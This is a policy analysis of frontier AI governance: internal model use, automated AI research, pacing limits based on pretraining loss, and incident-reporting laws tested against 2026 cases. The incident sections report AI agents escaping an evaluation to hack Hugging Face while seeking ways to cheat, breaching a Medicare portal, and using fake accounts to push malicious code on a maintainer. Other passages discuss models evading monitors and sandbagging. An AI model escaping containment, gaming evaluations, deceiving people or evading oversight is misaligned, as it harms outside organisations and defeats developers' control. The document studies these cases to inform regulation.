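The main argument for keeping the model at the centre of governance is that the model limits what additions can achieve. The best-known gains from such additions, including Big Sleep's, relied on models at or near the frontier. A debugger doesn't make a poor model a good hacker, and a thousand copies of that model may only repeat the same mistake. There are also far fewer frontier models than products built on them, and a developer that runs its own model can block a dangerous use in every product that uses it at once.

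Goemans and colleagues accept that model-level rules remain relevant, but reply that as widely available models improve, more people can reach dangerous abilities by adding tools and computing time, even if the best results still require the best models. Their argument supports adding other rules much more strongly than replacing the existing ones. Heron's provider should test it with strong tools and plenty of computing time before release, because the provider knows the model best and can change it for everyone.

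Heron's provider can't test software that doesn't exist yet, so the duty to test the start-up's agent still has to fall on someone else. One modest rule would require a company to test its product, and share the results with the model's provider, if it has reason to think the product crosses a capability threshold that the model alone did not. Most companies would never have to run such a test, but the start-up would, because it already knows that its agent succeeds six times as often as Heron did.

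## Internal use, automated AI research and limits on the pace of progress

A developer can use a model for months before releasing it, and a rule triggered by release doesn't apply during that time. This mattered less when developers mostly just tested unreleased models. They now use new models to write code and run experiments for the next ones, so a model can have large effects before it is released.

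The delay also hides more progress when the pace increases. If a developer uses each model internally for six months before selling it, and the pace of progress doubles, those six months hide as much progress as a year did before. Flaws can also pass from one model to the next. A model that writes the graders for its successor's reinforcement learning might, by mistake or by design, reward the successor for concealing errors, and a filter on customers' requests wouldn't catch this.

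### What the laws require for internal use

Suppose Heron's provider finishes a stronger model, Osprey, in January 2028 and decides not to sell it. Instead, 500 copies of Osprey design and run experiments for the next model.

California's SB 53 covers Osprey through the provider's safety framework, which must address catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The provider must also send summaries of any assessments of this risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public might never learn that Osprey exists, because these summaries are exempt from California's public records law and a developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model.

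A one-sentence promise to monitor research agents might satisfy California's law but not New York's RAISE Act, which requires more detail. Neither law would stop the provider from using Osprey unless the provider's own framework prohibited it.

The European position is less clear. Whether the AI Act applies before a model reaches the market is disputed, and its Recital 97 excludes models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The provider could argue that its research fits this description. The Commission could answer that research on the next product is essential to providing it, and that under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

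A signatory of the code of practice has less room to argue, because it has agreed to keep developing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. But a signatory's detailed report to the AI Office is due when it releases the model, so if the provider never releases Osprey, it might never have to write one.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled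 person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

That test has a fixed goal and a clear score. To study judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had pursued a wrong approach, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. For the best model of November 2025, the figure was 51 percent. The increase shows that models are improving, but not that they have better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had erred.

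During its eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR studied whether finished models are improving faster. It used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

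When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because of Anthropic's redactions.

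METR's Ajeya Cotra, who took no part in the assessment, estimated how much faster researchers must work for overall progress to double. Capabilities grow because developers use more training compute and find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.

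Finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' time. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which the two matter equally, so tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing power takes nine times (3²) as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten by now because each new improvement is harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. Both figures are rough, so their agreement only weakly supports either one.

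Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. A model reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values below and above 2, so it can't be used to determine whether a company has passed the threshold. The company decides that itself, under a policy it can rewrite.

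### Anthropic's measures of its own research

A capability index shows acceleration only after it has happened. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures of the research process itself: how much AI research AI performs, how well the company can oversee and interrupt its AI agents, and how it divides its compute.

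Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Claude's share of the code is much higher, presumably because an engineer can let a model write nearly all of a program and still decide what the program is for. A regulator that tracked only code would therefore overestimate how close research is to full automation. The 26 percent figure also depends on how Anthropic decides who led a piece of work, so it might not be comparable with another company's figure.

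The oversight measure matters because agents take so many actions. If a monitor checked 99 percent of ten million actions a day, 100,000 would still go unchecked. Compute allocation can give earlier warning than benchmarks. A company that raised the share of its chips used for research from 30 to 60 percent could run twice as many experiments without buying any hardware, but its models might not change for months.

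Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations monitor these measures. It expects the numbers to change if companies agree to slow down together.

### What a pacing limit is

A pacing limit caps how fast capabilities, or the inputs to them, may grow. A developer could breach such a limit without releasing a model, so the limit could cover Osprey where a release licence would not. It might be a ceiling that rises as safeguards improve, a maximum gain per year, or a restriction on research compute.

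The think tank IFP proposes that policymakers identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as running existing models for customers and building applications.

In September, Amodei argued that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that he made this argument while METR was measuring how much his own company had sped up. On 30 November he called for a "speed limit" and announced two voluntary steps, described in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve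 security and alignment, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

The effect of a two-week wait depends on how often a company upgrades the models that do its research. A company that upgrades every 60 days would instead upgrade every 74, which slows the cycle by about a fifth. If the cycle shrank to 14 days, the wait would double it. A fixed wait therefore has the most effect on rapid rounds of self-improvement, which Amodei most wants to prevent. The real slowdown would be smaller in both cases, because the older models keep working during the wait.

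### OpenAI's proposal to use pretraining loss

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, or equivalently pretraining loss, as a common measure (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training.

Suppose a model predicts a four-token passage one token at a time and gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of its probability. In base 2, the losses are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, for an average of 2. Perplexity is 2 raised to that average, or 4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might assign 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, for an average loss of 1.25 bits and a perplexity of about 2.4. Researchers usually use natural logarithms, which changes the units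 of the loss but not the perplexity.

Under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan summarises it, companies could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. For example, companies might agree not to train a model with a loss below 1.25 bits on a shared set of texts until their monitors caught 99 percent of planted sabotage attempts.

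Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the political case in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair if each company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough, but if someone else decides, a movable limit could still hold back a company that wasn't ready.

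Loss has advantages over training compute. A more efficient developer can reach the same loss with fewer operations, so a limit on loss would cover the efficient Claude models that fall below the 10^26 threshold in state law. Loss also remains useful after models have solved nearly every task in a benchmark. Developers know the loss at the end of pretraining, before they teach the model to do long tasks, and can use it to forecast how capable the model will be.

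A limit on loss would have allowed much of the past progress in AI. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit just beyond GPT-4's level might have permitted nearly everything the company achieved through post-training in those years. Pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3, so a limit would probably restrict more now.

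### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published the company's loss curve. He also raised three objections, described in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026).

**It leaves out reinforcement learning.** Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index. The table adds the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 from *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

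| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A loss limit between o3 and GPT-4.5 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at the AI safety group Aether, estimated how much this matters across the industry. He fitted a line to 19 reasoning models with downloadable parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict each model's capability score from its perplexity and release date. He found that scores rose 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. Progress would therefore continue at about 52 percent of its usual speed under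 a cap, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent.

Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading closed models. Under a real cap, companies would also put much more effort into later training than they did in his data. Such a cap could therefore at best roughly halve the pace of progress, though that would still be a large effect.

Developers could game a measure based on loss by changing training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its loss becomes infinite the first time such a token appears, however capable the model is. An inspector would notice that trick, but a slightly unusual mix of training data would be much harder to spot.

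A law that limited only pretraining could make training more dangerous. Companies would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of its recent incidents. A company could also spend the time below the limit developing better training methods, then improve its models very quickly once the limit rose.

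Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Companies could use these measures alongside Amodei's waiting period. Measuring capability after all training would fix the problem with o3, and testing whether a model can evade monitoring addresses the danger more directly than any measure of general ability.

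Kaplan's measures also have problems. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of evasion, and METR's work at Anthropic shows that estimates of research speed are uncertain even with months of access. Anthropic would also benefit commercially if regulators chose a measure that suited its own training methods, although this does not weaken Kaplan's first objection.

### The pacing clause in the SAFE AI Act draft

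The SAFE draft is the first bill in Congress to address the pace of AI development directly, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would let CAISI require companies to specify and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to frontier development. CAISI could also make them "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

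If Osprey's provider were in the United States, CAISI could use the clause to limit the provider's gains to 15 points a year on a capability index, or to cap the compute that Osprey's copies use for experiments. The draft's embedded government evaluators could check compliance with either limit.

The oversight rule might slow research more than an explicit cap would. If one employee had to approve 400 code changes in an eight-hour day, each change would get 72 seconds of review. CAISI could reasonably say that this isn't meaningful oversight, and the company would then have to hire more reviewers or make fewer changes. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck once people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it.

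The clause could slow gains in ability but not cap them permanently. A company limited to 15 points a year would take four years to make the gains it would otherwise make in two at 30 points a year. The clause also seems to let companies propose their own bounds, so its strength would depend on whether CAISI could reject a loose one. It would have little effect on a developer working entirely abroad.

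Timing may be the most serious weakness. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once. If Congress passed the law in January 2027, the bounds could not apply before July 2028. At twice the earlier pace, companies would by then have made as much progress as they used to make in three years.

### The case for slowing down

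The case for pacing limits begins with the claim that AI is speeding up AI research and will speed it up further. METR's findings support the first part reasonably well, at least for one company and for well-specified tasks. The second part is a forecast. Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation, in which each gain speeds up the next, would lead to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall, but mentions research judgement, chips and energy as possible obstacles. If progress did stall, a cap on growth would do little harm, because companies would rarely reach it.

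Supporters must also show that safety work won't speed up by as much. In an Anthropic experiment, AI agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, while two human researchers closed about 23 percent in a week. That suggests AI can speed up safety research considerably. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Nobody has a comparable score for whether a new model can be trusted, so it is plausible but unproven that safety work will speed up less.

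The time gained also has to be long enough to be useful. Six weeks might be enough to better protect a model's parameters, but probably not to solve an open scientific problem. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. Amodei appears to think much less time would be enough.

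**Rivals might not stop.** An American law can bind every American developer but not Chinese ones. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and halve their pace while Chinese companies don't slow down. The Chinese companies catch up after 18 months, when the Americans have made the progress they would otherwise have made in nine. The slowdown has therefore delayed that progress by nine months, the size of the original lead. A milder slowdown would produce the same delay over a longer period. The delay could be longer if Chinese progress depends on copying American methods, because Chinese companies would then slow down too.

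This arithmetic supports Lifland's view that a slowdown lasting years needs an international agreement that each side can verify. He wants the United States to pause AI research soon, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and to resume as slowly as it safely can if talks fail. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. The two positions differ less on a slowdown of a few months, because the American lead might be long enough to allow one. According to PyTorchKR, 1,386 employees of frontier companies asked the US government in September to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

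Every available measure is flawed, but combining them would help, because a company that hid its progress in pretraining would still have to hide it in tests of the finished model. Mowshowitz suggests starting with the trend within each company's own models, which avoids most of the difficulty of comparing models that use different training data and split text into tokens differently. Once these numbers had legal consequences, companies would have a stronger reason to distort them, so inspectors would need access to the training records as well as the final score.

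**Delay has drawbacks.** In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. A slower pace could mean more such deaths if stronger AI would have found treatments sooner. IFP's plan would reduce this harm by moving chips to existing models so that hospitals and laboratories could use them more in the meantime, but that wouldn't help patients whose treatment depends on a model nobody has built yet.

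Nobody can yet estimate how much risk a six-month delay would remove, so weighing that benefit against the lives that faster medical progress could save is largely guesswork. This favours limits that apply only after a specific warning sign, such as AI agents running most of a company's research with little human review, over a permanent cap on all progress. Such limits would not delay treatments for patients if the warning sign never appeared. But regulators would need to know what is happening inside companies before they have to act, and California gets only a summary every three months.

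## Incident reporting tested on the cases of 2026

An incident report can reach a regulator within days, much sooner than California's quarterly summaries, but a developer must file one only if the event meets the law's definition. Most of these definitions cover only events that cause death, injury or very large losses. In 2026, AI agents entered other organisations' computers several times, but no one was killed or injured.

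Mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI is new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the EU required it. California and New York have since passed their own reporting laws.

### What counts as an incident

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of these:

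- someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters without permission, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

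Deception is the only type of incident that counts even if it causes no harm. It doesn't count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit it, so developers can test for deception without reporting every successful test. New York's amended RAISE Act has the same rule and exception, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

California's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. New York allows 72 hours instead of 15 days, and the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to require a report. California requires a report only when an incident has definitely happened, according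 to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

The EU's definition is wider. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper notes that the AI Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The Act requires a report "without undue delay", and the code of practice turns this into deadlines of 2 to 15 days. The code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition doesn't mention.

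A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The term appears three times in the code but nowhere in the AI Act, as Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and a near miss can oblige them to reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model. The AI Office receives those updates, so it may eventually learn of a near miss that no one had to report when it happened.

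| Framework | Triggering harm | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from misused parameters or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, police or another authority | Only dangerous deception of the developer |
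| RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California | 72 hours, including on reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | Department of Financial Services; in the 24-hour case, police or another authority | As in California |
| AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, infrastructure, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights rules | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
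| Code of practice | The Act's harms and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | As in the AI Act | Considered in risk assessments, but no separate report |

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed public and non-public files, according to the government's account in Coker (2026), *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days later, in an email to a public inbox.

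Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reconstructs the delay from OpenAI's statement and press reports. OpenAI found the breach in mid-August, while reviewing older training and evaluation activity after the Hugging Face hack. It said it had meant to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, but should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Australian officials were also slow. They read the email on 11 September, told the country's cyber intelligence agency on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

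OpenAI probably did not have to report the incident to California, because nobody was hurt. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called its direct effects minor, though he called the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI would have had to report it if the agent had also deceived the company to avoid its monitoring, in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk. If OpenAI had discovered such deception on 15 August, its report to the Office of Emergency Services would have been due by 30 August.

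Whether OpenAI had to report the incident under the European rules depends mainly on what was in the non-public files. If they were sensitive enough to make this a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI, which has signed the code, had to report it to the AI Office within five days, by about 20 August. OpenAI could object that the harm was in Australia, but the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't explicitly require the harm to happen in Europe.

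Neither law would have helped Australia directly, because neither requires a developer to tell an organisation that the developer's model has broken into its computers. A government could fix this with a short rule requiring developers to notify victims at the same time as the regulator.

The deadlines also start only when the developer discovers the incident or its model's involvement, which in this case was about eight weeks after the breach. A developer that monitors its agents badly therefore has longer to report. OpenAI proposed a partial remedy in August, when it asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents such as breaking into computer systems, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

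OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and one expert told Fortune that the new rules could also protect OpenAI's lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. OpenAI says its own stronger safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", which a smaller developer might find hard to bear. That is a reason to match monitoring to what a company's agents can do, but a weak reason to let a company run agents capable of hacking without monitoring them.

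### Hugging Face and the compute threshold

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that two of its models had carried out the breach after escaping from an internal cybersecurity evaluation. The models were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on the evaluation. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited.

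Even if OpenAI had trained both models with more than 10^26 operations, the compute threshold that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish blamed, it would have owed California a report under SB 53 only if the hack met the definition of a critical safety incident. The hack injured nobody, and nothing suggests that it caused anything like $1 billion in damage.

The incident might still have qualified as deception if the models misled OpenAI about what they were doing. Getting past OpenAI's containment is not enough to show this, because a model can break through a barrier without misleading anyone. The exception for evaluations might not have applied, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, and escaping from the test is a different behaviour. OpenAI knew about the incident by 21 July, so a report would have been due by 5 August.

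So lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would not have made the hack reportable in California unless the models had deceived OpenAI. Legislators who want similar hacks reported also need to change the definition of an incident.

In Europe, OpenAI did report the hack to the AI Office. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones. Under the code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches, the report was due by 26 July at the latest. The duty to report depends on how serious the breach was and whether the Act covers models that a company is still testing, which lawyers dispute. The Commission could not yet have enforced this duty, because its new powers began only days after the first reports of the hack (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous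 AI Tests Regulators*).

Hugging Face knew about the attack but did not know who was behind it, and OpenAI had the records that could identify its models. An office that received reports from both companies could have connected the two reports. New York's reporting system will be open to the public as well as developers, according to IRMI, so a victim could report an incident even if the developer had noticed nothing.

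### The British test

In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real project's maintainer to accept malicious code. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. The institute said in October that no harm had resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Anthropic did not have to report the incident to California, because the model deceived the maintainer and SB 53 counts deception only when the developer is the one deceived. This limit is odd, since a model that invents people to manipulate a stranger shows much the same skill it would need to manipulate its developer's staff.

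Under the European code, the duty to report depends on whether the attempt succeeded. If the project had accepted the malicious code and users had installed it, Anthropic might have had five days from learning of its model's involvement to tell the AI Office. That didn't happen, so the test was a near miss, which Anthropic should consider in its risk assessments but didn't have to report separately. The reporting gap mattered less here than in Australia because a government body ran the test and knew what had happened. But the duties in both laws apply to developers, so neither law would have required the institute to inform California or Brussels.

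### What OpenAI chose to publish

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. It published them after outsiders had exposed one. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. It wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

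A week later, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said that the agents had used the site to do harmless tasks and retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv thinks this may mean that OpenAI interprets "serious incident" narrowly.

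Hennis wrote on 8 September that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report about the wiki case, but Euractiv wrote ten days later that OpenAI had not reported it. Hennis doubts that the Act required a report, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure stopped working.

Voluntary disclosure gave the public many more cases than the legal duties did. Some involved behaviour that no statute clearly covers, which is useful for researchers and other developers to know about. However, OpenAI decided which cases to publish, when, and in how much detail, so nobody outside can tell how many it left out. OpenAI can also stop publishing them at any time. A competitor may look safer than OpenAI simply because it publishes nothing, which gives every company a reason to publish less.

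A developer can't lawfully leave an awkward case out of a compulsory report if it meets the definition, but the public may never see the report. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the legislature an annual report, from 1 January 2027, on the incidents it has reviewed. The office must combine and anonymise the information, so readers will learn much less about any single incident than they can from OpenAI's own list.

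Companies may also worry that a report will be taken as an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission's reporting template states that it is not one, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. That should make it easier to report a doubtful case, though the Commission can still use the information to open an investigation.

### Too few reports or too many

If a law requires a report only after deaths or a billion dollars in losses, the regulator may not learn of a problem until the disaster the law was meant to prevent has happened. The intrusions at Medicare and Hugging Face were useful warnings because they did little damage. Officials could have used them to ask whether other developers' agents had the same weakness.

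A very broad definition would fail differently, by producing so many reports that the regulator could easily miss one about another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. Suppose six developers each run agents that take ten million actions a day, and one action in 100,000 breaks a rule. If every breach required a report, the regulator would receive 600 a day, or 219,000 a year. Each of the 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit would have to read about 24 reports every working day, and most would concern things like an agent opening the wrong file.

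I think a better definition would list specific events, whether or not they caused harm. For example, a law could require a report within five days whenever a developer's model enters an outside organisation's computers without permission, or tries to plant malicious code there. All three cases above would qualify, including the British test, but the agent that opened the wrong file would not. The rule would probably not cover the wiki incident, since posting on a public website isn't a break-in. Legislators would have to add new kinds of event as agents found new ways to cause trouble.

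Developers could report lesser events in a quarterly summary that gave both the number of breaches and the number of agent actions. If a company had 40 breaches in a billion actions one quarter and 60 in three billion the next, the number of breaches would have risen by half, but the rate per action would have halved. Without the number of actions, a regulator might punish a company whose agents were becoming safer.

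A wider definition could also improve companies' own risk assessments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists investigations of "serious incidents or critical safety incidents" among the evidence it may use. These are the terms in the European and Californian laws, so if the legal definitions covered more near misses, the framework would cover them too, without any change to its wording.

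## Provisions that let rules change as AI advances

California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to cover a new kind of incident. Changing the EU's AI Act also normally takes the full legislative procedure, but the European Commission can change some parts itself, including the compute threshold for models with systemic risk (European Commission, 2025).

Legislators have at least six ways to keep a frontier AI law current, and one law can use several of them.

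| Device | Example | Who acts | Evidence | Speed | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number an agency may amend | AI Act, Article 51(3) | European Commission | Progress in algorithms and hardware | Months, once the Commission decides to act | Parliament or Council can object |
| A definition that moves with the frontier | AI Act, Article 3(64) | AI Office, when it applies the definition | Comparison with the most advanced models | Immediate in principle | Provider can go to court |
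| Scheduled review | SB 53 | Department of Technology, then the legislature | Technical developments | A year, plus the time to pass a bill | Legislature decides |
| Codes and standards | EU code of practice | Outside experts | Expert judgement and industry practice | Nine months for the first code | Commission and member states assess the result |
| Duties that start when a capability appears | Company capability thresholds | Developer or tester | Evaluations | Immediate | Anyone able to dispute the result |
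| Expiry clause | The Commission's power to amend the AI Act | Legislature | Experience with the law | A fixed date | Legislature can let the power lapse |

### The Commission's power to change the threshold

The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" by delegated act, which lets it change specified parts of an EU law without a new law. Under Article 97, the Commission must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six.

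The law firm Pinsent Masons reads the provision as a statutory duty. But the provision sets no deadline, and the Commission decides when a change is necessary. A member state could sue the Commission for failing to act, but it would have to persuade the Court of Justice that the old number could no longer be defended.

The provision also doesn't specify whether a change should raise or lower the threshold. It mentions two developments that might justify a change, "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it.

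The European Commission has said updates should ensure that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". That favours raising the threshold as training runs grow. The Commission has also said it could add further thresholds, which would let it keep a low compute figure and combine it with another test.

### The dispute over 10^25

In 2023, EU negotiators set the threshold for "systemic" AI models at 10^25 operations. By July 2025, France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported revising the threshold along with a way to rebut the classification. The Act already lets a provider argue that its model is an exception, so they presumably wanted something clearer or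 easier to use. The Commission planned to brief member states in September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital law.

That simplification package, the Digital Omnibus, appeared in November without a new threshold. The trade group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the Commission had missed a chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold" (Armangau, 2025, *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*).

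In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models might pass the EU's training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

The Commission had apparently still not changed the compute threshold by early December. In June the AI Office published answers to common questions, including how the threshold affects a model's classification, but Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* mentions no plan to change the figure. The Commission did not appoint the members of the scientific panel that advises the office until June, ten months after the duties on general-purpose models began to apply. The panel might be expected to consider the threshold, but European Commission's *AI Act scientific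 panel holds second regular meeting* does not list it among the topics discussed on 23 November, which included evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control.

The case for raising the threshold is that more ordinary models exceed it every month, which adds expensive duties for their providers and more documents for a small AI Office to read.

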